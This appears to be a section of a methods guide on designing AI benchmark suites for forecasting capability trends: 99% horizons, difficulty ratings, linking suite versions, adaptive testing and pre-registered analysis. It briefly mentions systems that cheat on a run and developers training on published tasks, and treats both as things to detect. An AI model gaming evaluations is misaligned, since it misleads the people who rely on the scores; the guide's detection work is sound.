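Some users care about the tasks that a system almost never fails. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A number of that size makes sense because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tasks in a row only 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

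The 300 tasks have to be independent. With three tasks per family and r = 0.5, the designer would need 600 tasks in 200 families. At the example's prices, one band would then cost 2,400 units, twice the whole budget.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires tasks that are nearly free of faults. If one in 50 is broken, no system can score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon comes out as zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. For most forecasts, the money would be better spent on extending the suite's range of difficulty.

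### Record what makes each task hard

A designer can't measure the threshold of a task that no system solves, so it has to be predicted from features of the task, most commonly the time humans take to complete it. The designer should record every human attempt, including failures, and who made it, because the average times depend on judgment calls. For example, METR estimates that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise its averages by about 25%.

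A task feature that seems relevant may not predict whether models succeed. According to METR, OpenAI found that the price of tasks in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR would have expected price to be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need, and does not explain the result in its note.

The ADeLe Team developed a broader alternative, a set of 18 ability ratings, and tested it by predicting each model's results on new questions. The team measured accuracy as the chance that the method ranks a question the model solved above one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 15 models, the average was about 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. Because accuracy fell so little, the ratings probably capture something general about difficulty.

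This evidence is incomplete for forecasting because ranking tasks correctly doesn't show how far apart their thresholds are. Also, none of the 15 models is newer than OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's first reasoning models, and the team is asking for help with an updated version. A designer should rate the unsolved tasks now, predict the order in which systems will solve them, and check that prediction as new systems arrive.

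The designer should also record whether one ability can make up for another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. If a group of tasks allows this, different systems can solve them in different ways, and the tasks' thresholds will probably be spread out. If every task in the group requires the same level of one ability, none will be solved until a system reaches that level.

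The ratings can also show when a suite's content doesn't match its label. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the abilities needed to answer their questions. The highest validity score was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero.

### Keep tasks in common between versions

Designers eventually have to replace faulty and exhausted tasks. To continue a trend after the change, a forecaster has to convert old scores to the new scale, using either tasks that appear in both versions or systems that took both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that using shared systems suits AI, because the same models can answer every question, which people rarely can.

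Old systems can be re-scored on a new suite only while they are still available. METR re-scored 14 of its 33 models on its new suite. It left out the others, partly because some were no longer public and some would have needed major changes to their tool software.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven systems on the old and new suites by fitting a line through their logarithms. A slope of 1 would mean the new suite had changed every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing METR's old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days METR measured on the new suite. Most of the apparent speedup therefore comes from the change of scale.

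With seven systems, the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which corresponds to doubling times of 162 to 119 days. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 common systems. Choosing systems from the whole range of scores could reduce that number.

Shared tasks would strengthen the link between versions of a suite. METR's revision removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and altered 53, leaving 102 unchanged. A forecaster can compare systems on those 102 alone to see how much of the shift comes from the new and altered tasks. The new test software made little difference overall, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software when METR ran five models on the old tasks with both.

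Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, developed a way to link question sets that works as follows:

1. Fit the difficulty of the first set's questions, using models that have answered them all.
2. Choose about 100 representative questions from the set as anchors.
3. When a new set arrives, estimate its difficulty while keeping the anchors' values fixed.
4. Test later models on the anchors alone and predict their full scores.

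Across more than 400 models, the predictions were off by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. Anchor questions drawn from the whole range of difficulty worked much better than those that separated models most sharply. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable, far more than METR has. The test was also easier than a real revision, because Habba and colleagues added the sets in random order, while real suites tend to add harder tasks over time.

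Costa's audit of 62 systems found only seven with both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon, so anyone who wants to predict METR's horizons from compute has seven data points. None of the 35 open-weight systems (those anyone can download) had a horizon, but all had compute estimates. Running each version of a suite on a fixed panel of open models would therefore help designers fill this gap, and the models, once downloaded, would remain available for the next revision.

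### Keep tasks private and check for targeted training

Developers can train on any task that a program can grade. Keeping a suite's tasks secret therefore prevents developers from training on those exact tasks, but not on similar ones. METR notes that to keep gradable tasks from overstating real-world performance, a designer would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training, which is hard.

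With the 100-family suite, the designer can check in two ways. The first is to publish one randomly chosen task from each family and keep the other two private. At a 50% score with r = 0.5, the gap between a system's public and private scores has a standard error of 4.3 points, so a gap of more than about 9 points would be hard to explain by chance.

This check could miss training on the published tasks if the system learned a skill that also solves the private ones. To catch that, the designer can publish every task in a third of the families and keep the other families private. The standard error then doubles to 8.7 points. The designer would also have to compare the gap with the gaps for older systems, since the published families might be easier.

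Odd patterns of results can provide another warning. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models and more than 5,000 safety questions, audits benchmarks with person-fit statistics. These measure how surprising a pattern of answers, such as passing hard questions while failing easy ones, is given the test-taker's ability. A strange pattern can help the designer decide which results to check for targeted training, but it doesn't prove that such training took place, since a system may just have unusual strengths.

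### Choosing tasks that separate systems well

With a large pool of candidate tasks, a designer can keep those that give clear results. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define two quantities for a benchmark:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over a model's last few training snapshots / their average score

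If models of similar compute score between 40% and 60%, with an average of 50%, the signal is 0.4. If one model's score typically varies by one percentage point near the end of training, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were better predictors of which training data would work best in a larger model (a correlation of 0.79). Benchmarks with less noise had smaller errors when a scaling law predicted the performance of a 13-billion-parameter model (a correlation of 0.65 between noise and error). Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, instead of all 57, improved accuracy in identifying the best training data by 2.6 percentage points.

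Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with the most errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about 7 would overlap by chance.

Changing the score helped more than dropping subjects. Replacing pass rates with the loss per byte on the correct answer raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and cut the relative forecast error from 23.6% to 1.0%. The two errors aren't directly comparable, because a 1% error in loss can become a larger error in the pass rate.

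Adaptive testing chooses different tasks for each system. In Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, a program estimates a model's ability after each answer and picks the question with the highest value of

information = a² p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated chance of success and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For the same a, a question with p = 0.5 gives about five times as much information as one with p = 0.95.

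The team fitted the question values on 102 models and tested the method on snapshots of six other models. The table shows the results with 100 questions per benchmark. The rank error is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. The last column shows how much scores jump between snapshots.

| Method | Rank error | Variation between snapshots |
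|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the gain in rank accuracy comes from estimating ability, and most of the gain in stability comes from choosing questions adaptively. The adaptive set also contained fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU questions.

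Both selection methods favour tasks on which current models differ, which is a serious drawback for forecasting. A task that every model fails has no signal. In adaptive testing, all the questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger model would soon reach questions that the program can't tell apart. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly, but a refit comes after the new models, so it can't help predict them.

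*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps a question in its fixed set only if at least one model on a panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, and generates harder questions when a stronger model arrives. This method also measures the new model well but doesn't help forecast its performance. A designer can use these methods to trim the solvable part of a suite, but should keep the unsolved tasks in a separate set.

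Adaptive tests also need a limit on how many tasks come from one family, since the most informative tasks could all be variants of one problem. They need plenty of data, too. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. A suite with results from only 26 systems, like the one Nguyen and Fithian analysed, is better off giving every system the same tasks.

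### Fix the analysis before seeing new systems

A forecaster who chooses the curve after seeing new results can nearly always find one that fits, and the choice can greatly change the forecast. METR cites the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One parameter in that model sets how the difficulty of each further doubling in time horizon changes, and altering it alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

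Costa lists what a defensible forecast should report, and most of it can be written down before the next system appears. A plan for a task suite should include:

- the version of the suite, the weight of each family and the rule for removing a faulty task;
- the tools, time and tokens that each system gets, with a separate set of practice tasks for adjusting the software;
- the rule for rescoring a run in which the system cheated;
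- the formula, the input variable and the systems in the fit;
- the forecast with its interval, the simple rule it has to beat, and the date on which someone will check it.

The plan shouldn't stop anyone from correcting a mistake, such as the penalty that flattened METR's curves. The forecaster can publish the original and corrected results together, so readers can see how much the correction changed them.

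### A predictable suite or a representative one

Similar tasks make forecasting easier. In a suite of 300 debugging problems, whatever improves debugging will raise the whole score, and the curve will probably be smooth if the thresholds are well spread. The forecast may then be accurate but of little use for other kinds of work. A suite that also covers computer use, negotiation and research planning would represent more of the economy, but those skills may improve at different rates.

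Suppose a suite has two groups of tasks, and a system's horizon is one hour on both. The horizon doubles every four months on the first group and every twelve months on the second, so after two years it is 64 hours on the first and 4 hours on the second. The geometric mean of the two has doubled every six months and is now 16 hours, which is four times too short for the first group and four times too long for the second.

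Automatic grading makes the conflict worse, because it favours tasks with a clear right answer. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Human grading would make a suite more representative, but it costs more and adds the graders' inconsistency to the scores.

The designer must either publish one headline number or fit a separate law to each group of tasks. The main argument for a single number is precision. The 100-family suite has 150 effective tasks, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points. Splitting it into five groups leaves 30 effective tasks in each and raises each group's standard error to 9.1 points. Five forecasts also give more chances for a false alarm. If each has a correct 95% interval and the errors are independent, at least one will miss 23% of the time. Fixing a single target in advance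 also makes it harder to publicise only the group that happened to do well.

The argument for several scaling laws is that people need forecasts about particular kinds of work. A company can weight the forecasts for groups of tasks to match its own workload, but it can't recover those forecasts from an average. The ADeLe Team argues that any single dimension has limited power to explain or predict performance, and Costa recommends a portfolio of measures. Hofmann and colleagues provide some direct evidence, since they got better results from a separate ability scale for each benchmark than from one scale for all six.

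Averages aren't always easier to predict. When Heineman and colleagues forecast the loss per byte of a 13-billion-parameter model, the relative error was 11.3% for an average of six mathematics tasks, but 7.5% for GSM8K and 1.1% for a harder set of mathematics problems. Averaging the last few snapshots of the smaller models cut the 11.3% error to 2.3%, so noise in the data behind the fit caused much of the error.

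A good compromise is to fit the groups together and pull each group's slope towards the common one, with a stronger pull where the data are thin. The weight on a group's own slope is

w = V / (V + SE²)

where V is the true variance of slopes between groups and SE is the standard error of that group's slope. Suppose scores rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute on average, and true slopes vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3. If one group shows a slope of 15 with a standard error of 4, then w = 9/25 = 0.36 and the estimate is 11.8. The headline number is then an average of the group forecasts, with weights that the designer fixed in advance.

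The number of groups should depend on the number of families. Error bars become unreliable with fewer than about 20 families per group, so the 1,200-unit suite can support five groups at most. A designer who wants ten needs about twice the budget, or must accept that some group forecasts will mostly reflect the common trend.
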